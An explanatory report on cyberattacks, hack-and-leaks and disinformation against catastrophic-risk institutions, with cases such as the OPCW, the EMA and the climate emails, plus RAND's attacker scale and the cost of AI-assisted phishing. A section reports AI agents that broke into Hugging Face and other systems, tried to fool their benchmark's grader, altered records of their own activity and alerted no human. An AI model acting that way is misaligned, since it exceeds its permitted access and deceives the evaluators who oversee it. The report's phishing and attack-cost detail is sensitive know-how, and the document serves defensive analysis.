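# AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation against institutions that work to prevent catastrophes

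## Which institutions work to prevent catastrophes, and how could an attack weaken them?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a global scale, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of control over advanced AI. Risk-reduction institutions are public and private organisations that try to make such events less likely or less severe. Governments, treaty bodies, universities and charities run them.

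Hackers, spies and propagandists can attack these organisations as they attack any other, and AI tools lower the cost of some of their methods. These targets are unusual because a successful attack mostly harms people outside the organisation. A shop bears most of the loss from a robbery, but if someone discredits a health agency during an epidemic, most of the loss falls on people who never hear of the attack.

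Writing on the subject often fails to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that someone attacked an institution, that the attacker used AI, and that the attack did damage. For example, proof that someone stole an institution's emails shows that an attack happened, but not that the attacker used AI or that the theft did damage.

### The institutions

AI safety research groups study how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. One is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Policy groups make the case for that control to governments. ControlAI, for example, campaigns in Britain for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. According to *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026), it briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in just over a year, and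 112 lawmakers have backed its campaign.

Model evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities, often before release. Examples include METR, a non-profit in California, and the AI Security Institute, part of the British government.

In biosecurity, large health agencies such as the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention watch for outbreaks and coordinate the response. Smaller groups, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, study how to prevent both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Arms-control inspectorates check whether states keep their promises about weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons covers chemical arms. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate, so biosecurity depends more on health agencies and private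 researchers.

A few funders support many of the private groups. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded work on both AI and biosecurity. A funder is an attractive target because its files describe the plans and weak points of many organisations.

### What makes them exposed

The WHO and the IAEA have security departments, but a policy group with a dozen employees usually has nobody working full-time on security, and money alone does not fix this quickly. In June 2019, two Open Philanthropy staff members, Zabel and Muehlhauser, reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that the funder had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help its grantees and still had not found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, in more prestigious jobs. The funder was also wary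 because the person it hired would learn every grantee's weaknesses, and grantees might feel unable to refuse help from someone their funder had sent.

One reader of the post objected that he had hired security consultants several times without unusual trouble. He was told that Open Philanthropy wanted someone rarer, who could think through attacks by states on organisations with unusual secrets. So Zabel and Muehlhauser were describing a shortage of people who could plan against the strongest attackers. Anyone willing to spend some time and a modest budget could already buy ordinary protection in 2019.

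Openness is another weakness. Campaigners, grant officers and outbreak investigators all have to publish their addresses, answer strangers and open what strangers send them. ControlAI, as Alfour explains, gets its meetings with politicians through cold emails. Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, call human operators "generally the weakest part of a computing system". Their examples show how little an attacker may need. In 2020 intruders, who were probably teenagers, manipulated a few Twitter employees, got into the company's internal tools and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. A group called Lapsus$, which also seems to have included teenagers, broke into the chip designer Nvidia, and in its attacks it often used employees' personal accounts to reach company ones. This is likely to be even easier in a small charity,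 where people may work from their own phones and laptops.

Many of these organisations also hold information that others want. Evaluators have non-public information about AI models, inspectors hold confidential details of a state's industrial sites, and biosecurity researchers keep notes on where defences against a disease are weak. Even a group with no secrets may be targeted if an attacker believes it has some. Ladish and Heim write that AI governance researchers, who study how states and companies should control the technology, may become targets "if they are perceived to possess strategic information" about systems under development.

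Finally, most of these institutions have influence only as long as people trust them. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish one, and its findings matter only as much as governments believe them. A health agency can recommend a vaccine, but in most places people decide for themselves whether to take it. AI safety groups have had less trust than either. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on keeping AI aligned with human aims as "very fringe". Another researcher, Naomi Saphra, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Those doubts were sincere, but they can make a smear against these groups easier to believe.

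### Cyberattacks, influence operations and the hack-and-leak

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines information security as protection against "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information and the systems that hold it. Ladish and Heim adopt this definition. It suggests defining a cyberattack as a deliberate attempt to do any of those things through a computer system, such as reading a researcher's email or secretly changing a number in her spreadsheet.

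An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Disinformation is content that someone spreads knowing it is false or misleading. The two can overlap, but either can occur without the other. A government that pays for a hundred fake social media accounts to post accurate but unflattering facts about a laboratory is running an influence operation without disinformation. A company that lobbies against AI regulation under its own name is not running an influence operation, even if its claims are misleading. Someone who believes a false story and repeats it is neither running an influence operation nor spreading disinformation.

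A hack-and-leak combines the two kinds of attack. The attacker steals private documents and publishes them, sometimes altered, to damage their owner. The best-known case comes from party politics. According to a US indictment of July 2018, Russian military intelligence officers stole emails in 2016 from Democratic Party organisations and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They released material through DCLeaks, a website that posed as the work of American activists, and through "Guccifer 2.0", an invented lone hacker. Much of the material was genuine, and the deception was mainly about who was publishing it and why.

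Leaking stolen documents works well against an institution that depends on its reputation. Real documents make the whole release credible, including any forged pages mixed in with them. The victim can expose a forgery only by saying which of the other pages are authentic, which confirms the theft and sends reporters back to read them. Even with no forgery, a few blunt sentences taken from thousands of private messages can make an ordinary organisation look cynical.

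### Five kinds of damage

The most obvious damage is the theft of dangerous or strategic information. Zabel and Muehlhauser give the example of a researcher who lists the gaps in a country's defences against certain pathogens so that others can close them. The list would be just as useful to a bioterrorist. They report that worry about such leaks was already hampering their grantees' study of important biological risks, so poor security can hold back research even when nobody has attacked it. They also expect an AI company, even one with a comfortable lead, to be more willing to spend months on safety checks if it is confident that rivals cannot steal its work.

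Altered files are harder to notice than deleted ones. An intruder who changes the record of a safety test could make a dangerous model look harmless, and the evaluator would then vouch for it in good faith. Altered results can end up in reports and influence decisions, and once an institution discovers one, it has to recheck the others.

Attacks can also drain an institution's money and staff time. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt on LessWrong) cites a fraud at the engineering firm Arup. Scammers used live deepfaked video to pose as the firm's finance chief and other colleagues on a call, and an employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transfers. Arup is a large company that does not work on catastrophic risk, but a loss one-hundredth that size could close a small charity. The lost time can do more damage than the lost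 money. If a five-person team spends a month rebuilding its accounts, it loses five person-months of work.

An attack's damage to public or official trust can outlast its other effects. If a forged email persuaded several governments that a weapons inspector had taken instructions from a rival of the state under inspection, that state would have an excuse to reject the inspector's next report, whatever the evidence in it. Exposing the forgery later would help, but some people who heard the accusation would never hear the correction.

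Finally, attacks can do damage through fear. A scientist who finds her home address online beside a photograph of her children may stop speaking in public or take a job in another field. Only a handful of people work on some questions in AI safety and biosecurity, so one resignation can end a line of research, whereas the work would continue in a discipline with thousands of specialists.

The official definition of information security covers theft, sabotage and disruption, which better-protected computers make harder, but it mostly leaves out distrust and fear. Even an institution with faultless security can suffer both, because an attacker only has to spread a story to an audience. A single hack-and-leak can do nearly all of this damage at once. The thief keeps the files, the staff lose weeks to the response, the public sees the worst sentences, and the people who wrote them start putting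 less in writing. It is much harder to tell whether such losses would noticeably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The answer depends partly on whether the attacker is an amateur or an intelligence service.

### Where the concern came from

Concern about stolen information goes back at least to a 2019 post by Zabel and Muehlhauser. They worried mainly about leading AI projects, whose technology a reckless or malicious group might steal, and biosecurity researchers, whose notes might help a state weapons programme. They estimated existing demand for security specialists in catastrophic-risk work at roughly 3 to 15 people and thought it more likely than not that it would exceed 25 within ten years.

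Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI policy at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, took up the argument in a post on 2 May 2022. Their first concern was again AI companies. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that the core problem was how to protect these companies from state actors. In the 2022 post, he and Heim also named two other groups at risk, the suppliers of AI companies and researchers who study AI governance, and urged strategic research organisations to invest in security too.

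The post drew its evidence from related fields. Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. Buyers of Pegasus, a commercial spying tool that could take full control of an iPhone without any action by its owner, used it against human rights activists. Ladish and Heim reasoned that agencies in dozens of countries already had the tool and could easily use it against people who work on AI policy. They inferred this from capability and motive, as the post describes no break-in at an AI policy group. The Pegasus comparison is the stronger of the two because it involved states spending heavily to spy on small non-profit targets that had annoyed them.

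In 2023, a LessWrong user called trevor made a separate argument, about manipulation, in a series of posts. The earliest to raise the danger seems to be *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits* (trevor, 28 August 2023), which warned that information warfare could "damage or even decimate the AI safety community". *Sensor Exposure can Compromise the Human Brain in the 2020s* (October) and *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* (4 November) explain the reasoning at length.

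The argument is that states depend on information warfare, which depends on knowing how to steer people, and that this knowledge now improves mainly through progress in AI. The AI safety community wants to slow some of that progress, so on this argument it may be threatening the interests of very powerful organisations without realising it. The October post identifies social media platforms as the means, because they can try vast numbers of combinations of posts on billions of users and keep whatever changes their behaviour. According to the post, the same process could find what works on AI safety researchers.

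The argument about motive is reasonable: people who ask governments to restrain a strategic technology should expect some governments to take an interest in them. The argument about means is much weaker. The November post suggests that the best influence systems have grown ten times more effective every four years, but offers no measurement to support the figure. Platforms can learn what keeps people scrolling because they observe it millions of times a day. Learning how to change a particular researcher's convictions is much harder, because no platform observes those convictions and they may take years to shift. Another post in the series, *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, acknowledges that specific techniques are hard to trace. Its cases about AI safety are openly hypothetical. They include a feed tuned to reduce people's motivation to contribute and a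 company that studies the community's quarrels in order to widen them.

A reader of the October post replied that the warnings applied to everybody and that ordinary tracking data was worrying enough without speculation about hidden sensors. That seems right. The same post mentions in passing that outsiders might inflame a factional dispute by attacking each side while posing as the other. This is the most credible danger in the series and the least exotic. It would need only false accounts and some knowledge of who already dislikes whom.

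By May 2026, the worry about manipulation had become broader and better documented. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, Steinhardt defines "cognitive security" as people's ability to keep control over their own beliefs and actions, and treats it as a problem for everyone, beginning with children and the elderly. He cites frauds that have already happened and delusions that have developed during long conversations with chatbots, and he asks for independent tests of how AI systems affect their users. He does not claim that anyone is singling out AI safety researchers.

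## Who has attacked such institutions, and what did they want?

A teenager and an intelligence service can both send a deceptive email, but only the intelligence service can also send officers to the target's building. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines how AI companies can stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", or OC, according to the people, time and money behind them.

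| Level | People and time | Budget (up to) | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
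| OC4 | A hundred specialists, one year, with state support | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, with state infrastructure built over decades | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The experts also estimated the chance that a single operation at each level would succeed with each of 38 methods against an average technology company with only ordinary protection. For social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), they gave an amateur a 40 to 60 percent chance and anyone at OC3 or above more than 80 percent. Bribery and extortion had less than a 20 percent chance at the two lowest levels and 60 to 80 percent at OC3. Only states had much chance of getting their own candidate hired by the target.

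These figures are for a single operation. If an amateur has an even chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because an employee who spots the first one can warn colleagues, but this protects the institution only if someone actually passes the warning on.

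The scale has limits. The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what amateurs can do, and RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not an average. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND identified social engineering as a method that could change very quickly. The scale measures theft, so it is little help in judging how widely a state television channel can spread disinformation.

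It also ranks operations rather than organisations. A service that could mount an OC5 operation will often try something an amateur could do, because it takes little effort and frequently works. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that experts thought several methods were feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. Such methods succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes.

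### State intelligence services

An intelligence service may want to learn what an inspector or regulator has found before the findings are published, or to collect material to discredit them. Its ordinary operations are at level OC4. RAND estimates that each of the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year, so an institution can be a target without being a top priority.

The clearest case concerns the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia. The OPCW was working to verify the poison's identity when four Russians arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April and took up a position at a hotel next to its headquarters, according to Reuters' *Dutch Authorities Say They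 Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2018).

The GRU officers had brought equipment for intercepting and manipulating Wi-Fi traffic. On 13 April, Dutch military intelligence stopped them while they were still preparing to break in, and escorted them out of the country the same day. The defence minister told parliament about the operation on 4 October, in a letter published as the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018). Governments seldom publish their intelligence services' findings, but she explained that exposing the officers would hamper their future work abroad.

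The men left the equipment behind, and investigators found records on it showing that it had earlier been active in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. One of the officers had also worked on an operation against Malaysia's investigation of flight MH17, the airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

On the day of the Dutch announcement, American prosecutors charged seven GRU officers, including the four from The Hague. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the four travelled on diplomatic passports and planned to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory was analysing chemical agents for the OPCW, including the Salisbury poison. Three of the other defendants already faced charges over the 2016 thefts from the Democratic Party. No court has tested these accusations, and Russia's foreign minister called the trip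 to The Hague routine. But the Dutch caught the men beside their target with the equipment in the boot of a rented car. This is unusually strong evidence, because most attribution of cyberattacks relies on technical clues.

The officers' aim at the OPCW is less certain. The OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the poison on 12 April, the day before the Dutch escorted the officers out of the country, so stealing files could no longer have kept that finding from coming out. Stolen files could still have helped to discredit the finding, and the charges describe the same service using stolen files to discredit another kind of watchdog.

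Prosecutors allege that from 2016 GRU officers broke into the World Anti-Doping Agency and other sports bodies that had exposed Russia's state-run doping programme. The officers usually began with deceptive emails and sent a team abroad only when remote hacking failed or gave too little access. They then altered some of the stolen documents and published private or medical information on about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries under the name of an invented activist group, the Fancy Bears' Hack Team. They also wrote to about 186 reporters to promote the leaks, and promoted the resulting articles from their own accounts. Anti-doping is unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the method would transfer easily to a chemical weapons inspectorate, which also tests samples and reports unwelcome results about states.

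The attack in The Hague failed, and there is no public evidence that the four officers obtained anything from the OPCW. Others may also have targeted the organisation. The OPCW (2018) said it had observed more cyber activity against it since early that year, but it did not name a culprit.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, announced on 9 December 2020 that someone had broken into its systems. It was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines at the time. Stolen documents appeared online in January 2021. On 15 January the EMA said that the thieves had manipulated some of the emails before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

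Ten days later the EMA clarified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the thieves had selected and combined messages from different people, made screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. This kind of forgery is subtler than inventing an email and harder to rebut, because every sentence in it may be real. The agency also had to concede, in effect, that the emails were its own.

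The leak consisted of about 20 documents and 900 pages, mostly from the second half of November. They showed that staff had open questions about the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine and were apparently under heavy pressure from the European Commission to approve it quickly. The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money could not tell from the documents whether all the questions had been answered or whether the pressure had changed the timetable. It also complained that the agency's press office had been inconsistent about the manipulation and had refused to show proof of it, citing the police investigation. The refusal may have been legally sound, but it meant reporters could not check the agency's claim of manipulation against that proof.

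Nobody has publicly proved who was behind the break-in. Some press reports pointed to Russia because the files appeared on a Russian website, which is weak evidence, since other people can post there. In March, Reuters (2021) relayed a report by the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, whose unnamed sources blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies. According to Engadget, the sources said that the Chinese attack came in the first half of 2020 and the Russian one later. They said the Russians had access for more than a month and were interested in which countries were buying the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine and how much they had ordered. If that is right, the break-in began as ordinary commercial and political espionage, but the sources' account does not establish who published the files or why.

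The effect seems to have been small. The EMA said its approval timetables had not slipped. In early 2021, a Dutch government analyst assessed public trust in a note titled *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* ("EMA hack and leak not undermining Dutch trust in vaccines for now"). Conspiracy theorists and vaccine sceptics had shared the story eagerly and then moved on to other stories, while hardly anyone else paid attention. Willingness to be vaccinated was rising. The analyst warned that it was too early to rule out an effect, because the thieves had published only part of what they took and might time another release for the approval of the AstraZeneca vaccine. The note covers one country over a few weeks, so it cannot show what happened in places where people already trusted the authorities less.

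Intelligence services have since taken up AI. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, summarised a Bloomberg report that Chinese state-sponsored groups using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers found that the groups mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and less likely to refuse malicious requests. The same month the US government disclosed attacks on the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Senate, but did not say whether the attackers had used AI. An increase in state attacks would matter particularly to small institutions, because an intelligence service with limited staff would have less need to choose between attacking a ministry and attacking a charity.

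### State propagandists

Propagandists usually want to change what people believe or to give their own government a pretext, and can often do so without stealing anything. They use broadcasters, diplomats and networks of online accounts, resources that RAND's scale does not measure.

In March 2022, within two weeks of invading Ukraine, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The US Defense Department had openly supported these laboratories since 2005, through a programme that grew out of efforts to secure what was left of the Soviet weapons complex. The programme paid for safer storage of dangerous pathogens and better detection of outbreaks. Russia was therefore attacking a programme meant to reduce biological risk, and the accusation worked by making true facts about its funding seem sinister.

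On 11 March Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia then pursued its accusation that Ukraine had one under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It first used Article V, under which states consult one another about suspected problems. The members met in Geneva in September but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then became the first state to invoke Article VI, which allows a state to bring a complaint to the Security Council. On 2 November the Council rejected Russia's proposal for a commission of inquiry. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

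Russia made the accusation in its own name, so the diplomatic campaign was not an influence operation, and removing fake accounts would not have stopped it. The campaign was disinformation if the officials behind it knew the claim was false. They probably did, but that is hard to prove from outside.

Russia lost the vote, but ten members abstained, which meant that most of the Council had declined to reject the accusation outright. Russia had also taken up months of a small treaty's limited time with the subject. The treaty was a convenient place to raise it because it has no inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories and reported. It is harder to say how much the affair damaged cooperation on disease surveillance. Health ministries elsewhere now have a political reason to hesitate if they are offered American money for a laboratory, but it would take evidence from those ministries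 to show that any has refused.

### Companies, political groups and the stolen climate emails

A company or political group with a stake in regulation wants to stop, weaken or delay a rule. It may have far more money than the organisations it opposes, and the cheapest ways to use that money are legal, such as lobbying, advertising and paying for research. Covert methods carry a risk of exposure, so a group that uses them has reason to hire someone else to carry them out. RAND places industrial espionage organisations at OC3, which means that a client can hire attackers far more capable than itself.

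In at least one well-documented case, hired hackers targeted climate campaigners. In June 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed an operation that it named Dark Basin and linked to an Indian company, BellTroX. The hackers had sent deceptive emails to American non-profits, including several campaigning over what the oil company ExxonMobil had known about climate change. Citizen Lab did not establish who had paid for the operation, and ExxonMobil denied any involvement.

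The best-known attack on a scientific institution is the theft of emails from the University of East Anglia in England, whose Climatic Research Unit keeps one of the main records of global temperature. Thousands of the unit's emails and other documents appeared online on 17 November 2009, shortly before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement. According to the BBC's *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry*, the thieves had broken through several passwords and taken the material from a backup server. Investigators did not identify the hackers or anyone who might have hired them, and the police ended their investigation in July 2012 because the law allowed only three years to bring charges.

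The police called the theft sophisticated and carefully orchestrated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police close the investigation into ClimateGate* reported that they had concluded the thief was not an insider or a whistleblower, and had found no evidence that a state or a company defending its position was involved. This does not rule out a state. The timing suggests that the thief wanted to influence the summit or the coverage of it, but either a lone sceptic or a paid professional could have had that aim.

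Some phrases in the emails looked terrible on their own, and critics took them as evidence that scientists had manipulated data, kept opposing papers out of journals and withheld information. The university commissioned the fullest inquiry, *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010). The panel concluded that the scientists' "rigor and honesty as scientists are not in doubt" (quoted in Physics Today, 2010) and that their conduct had not prejudiced the advice given to policymakers.

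Satter (2010), in *'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists*, reported for the Associated Press that the panel mostly vindicated the scientists but criticised the unit for a lack of openness. The unit had resisted outsiders' requests for its data, some of them made under freedom of information law. This made the leak more effective, because people who had been refused information readily believed that the unit had something to hide. The thieves committed a crime and their supporters drew false conclusions, but the emails also exposed a real fault, which makes the case hard to treat purely as an attack.

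Two more investigations cleared the scientists of malpractice. About two years after the theft, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, partly funded by a group sceptical of climate science, published a separate temperature record with much the same result. This is stronger evidence than any inquiry because it did not depend on trusting the people who wrote the emails.

Whether the leak did lasting damage is still in dispute. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in climate change and trust in scientists had both fallen significantly, and they concluded that the affair was one of the causes. The loss of trust was mainly among people who were politically conservative or strongly individualistic, and Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any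 other source on global warming. Between the two surveys, the economy had also collapsed, a new president had taken office, press coverage of climate change had declined and the weather had been unusually cold. With only two surveys, it is difficult to separate the leak's effect from the effects of these other changes.

Big Think quotes Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford University, as saying that "the scientific community is overreacting to these events". He thought a sharp drop in regard for climate scientists very unlikely, though he based this on 30 years of experience with American opinion, not on a survey taken after the leak. The two views are largely compatible, because a leak can affect people who were already inclined to believe the worst and still hardly move the national average. For an institution that depends on a particular government or party, the opinion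 of that smaller group may matter more than the average.

None of these attacks needed AI. The climate emails, the attempt on the OPCW, the EMA leak and the Ukrainian laboratory accusations all came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. People did the work by hand, including slow tasks such as choosing the most damaging pages from a large archive and writing to reporters one by one.

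### Criminals, hostile individuals and insiders

Criminals want money, and most do not care what an organisation does as long as it can pay. A lone professional works at OC2 and a large syndicate at OC3. Their usual methods are payment fraud and ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until it pays. In May 2021, during the pandemic, a criminal group called Conti used ransomware against Ireland's public health service and forced it to shut down its computer systems nationwide. The health service lost the use of its records just as it would have in an attack by a hostile state, even though the gang had nothing against public health. A small research group is a less profitable target but may be an easier one, and attackers who send the same message to thousands of addresses do not pick individual targets.

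Hostile individuals act out of anger or conviction. On their own they are mostly at OC1, so harassment and threats are more realistic for them than a sustained network intrusion. Some also turn to violence. In August 2025 a man angry about COVID-19 vaccines opened fire on the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and killed a police officer. Although the shooting was neither a cyberattack nor an influence operation, it shows that an institution's reputation can affect the physical safety of its people, and that someone who spreads a false story about it can't control what believers do next.

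Insiders are a different problem because they already have access. RAND puts them at OC3 beside criminal syndicates, although insiders have far less money, because stopping either takes a similar investment. An insider may have a grievance, believe that the public should see something, or be under pressure from outside. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were more worried about threats that work through people than about any technical method. Many of these threats involve no disloyalty, such as an employee who says too much at a conference. Locking down the computers would not prevent this at an AI evaluator or a biosecurity group, where the secret may be an idea that can be explained in two sentences.

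Suspicion of insiders can also do harm when no insider was involved. For two and a half years after the East Anglia theft, people speculated that a disgruntled employee had done it. Edward Acton, the university's vice-chancellor, counted that theory among the misinformation that had damaged public understanding of climate change. Such a rumour would do more harm to a small team whose members suspect one another than to a university with thousands of staff.

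### AI agents without a human attacker

The attackers discussed so far are people or organisations. In 2026, several leading AI companies acknowledged that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, had taken unauthorised actions on outside computers during training or testing. No human had told the agents to attack those computers.

The most serious known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents from OpenAI ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including some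 belonging to a tool OpenAI uses to monitor its security.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to a benchmark test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. In August, OpenAI published its full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent investigation. The Center for AI Safety's summary of both describes a wider effort to find out how an automated system graded the agents' work, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents took part in the collective, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acknowledged in their messages that the evaluators had not intended this, and some of those agents stayed out of it, but none alerted a human.

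Words such as "motive" do not describe these systems well. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to accounts that credited the agents with excitement or sacrifice, arguing that AI systems "do not experience anything". An institution can assess the threat without settling that question, as long as it knows that the agents' activity was organised around passing tests and that a break-in became one of the steps.

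The attack on Hugging Face is relevant here because both the company that built the agents and outside investigators agree that AI systems carried it out, while most attacks leave doubt about whether the attacker used AI. The agents were also trying to corrupt an evaluation. Some of them successfully tested a way to alter the records of their own activity, and evaluators depend on those records being trustworthy. An organisation such as METR could face the same behaviour from a model it was testing, without any outside attacker. However, Hugging Face is a commercial platform, not a risk-reduction institution, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents were trying to weaken safety work as such.

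The agents are hard to place on RAND's scale. Taking over production machines at a technology company would normally be a respectable result for a skilled human team, which suggests roughly OC3. But the scale is based on people, months and dollars, and hundreds of copies of one model working in parallel can't easily be converted into any of these.

An earlier case is more disputed. In *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*, published in September 2026, Johnson (2026) described an investigation by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx. They concluded that OpenAI agents had made more than 2,000 malicious uploads to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but called their activity benign and said it had not been able to verify the claims about malicious software.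 The three researchers could see only what the agents had uploaded, so they did not know why the agents had done it or whether it had worked. But RubyGems' maintainers had to halt new registrations for four days to stop the uploads. A volunteer-run archive or a small charity would lose the same time to such uploads, whether or not they were strictly an attack.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic blamed failures in its operational security and in the alignment of its models, and planned to let METR study the incidents independently.

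One incident directly involved a risk-reduction institution, but as the host of the attacking AI agent rather than its target. According to a Reuters report summarised by the Center for AI Safety, an agent under test at Britain's AI Security Institute tried to add malicious code to a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas caught the attempt, believing that he was dealing with a human. Evaluators have to give dangerous systems some room to act to find out what they can do, so their possible attackers include the systems they are testing.

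## How does AI lower the cost of breaking into an organisation?

Most of the cost of a targeted break-in is labour. Someone has to find out who works at the organisation, write to them convincingly, look for weak points in its computers, explore the network and read the stolen data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this kind of work with no human attacker behind them, but most attackers are still people who use AI for part of the work. The amount of labour this saves them affects which organisations are worth attacking.

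### When an attack is worth trying

An attacker who wants a return has reason to try a target when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of trying one target.

In a hypothetical example, a criminal thinks one deceptive email to a small biosecurity charity has a 2 percent chance of producing something worth $3,000. The expected gain is 0.02 × $3,000, or $60. If researching and writing the email by hand costs $100 in labour, the criminal loses $40 on an average attempt and leaves the charity alone. If software does the same work for $1, the criminal makes $59 on an average attempt, so the charity becomes a target even though it is no richer or more careless than before. Writing to 1,000 similar charities would cost $1,000 and bring in about $60,000.

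Suppose a weapons inspector's files are worth $1 million to an intelligence service. The same 2 percent chance is then worth $20,000, or 200 times the price of the $100 email, so the service would have tried even without AI lowering the cost. States could always afford to attack their most important targets, so lower costs mostly expose institutions that used to be too small to justify the expense.

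The condition leaves out the work that follows a break-in. If $3,500 of human labour is needed to find and sell $3,000 worth of files, the attack loses money even when the email is free. Savings at the later stages of an intrusion therefore matter as much as cheap emails.

### Finding people and writing to them

An intrusion usually starts with research on the target's staff. O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, give the example of Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group that often targets Western foreign policy experts. Instead of combing through think tank staff lists, its hackers could ask a language model for people who study North Korea's nuclear weapons, a group that includes many arms-control researchers. The model could then write to each of them in fluent English. Mistakes in English used to expose attackers. In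 2016, a misspelling of "foundation" in a payment instruction helped to foil part of the theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

Attackers usually break in by spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person to obtain a login or install malicious software. Before language models, they had to choose between sending good messages to a few people and poor ones to many. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether AI had removed the need to choose. They built a tool that searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent a personal email. They tested it on 101 volunteers in four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12 percent of recipients to click on a link. Emails by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54 percent, and automated emails that a person had touched up got 56 percent. The tool's research was accurate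 and useful for 88 percent of the volunteers.

With about 25 people in a group on average, the difference between 54 and 56 percent isn't meaningful, but both figures are too far above 12 percent to dismiss. After clicking, a person still has to type in a password or open a file before the attack can succeed. More important for small institutions, O'Neill and Heiding write that automation may cut the cost of spear phishing by up to 99 percent at scale, the same drop as from $100 to $1 in the example above. The saving depends on scale because someone first has to build the tool.

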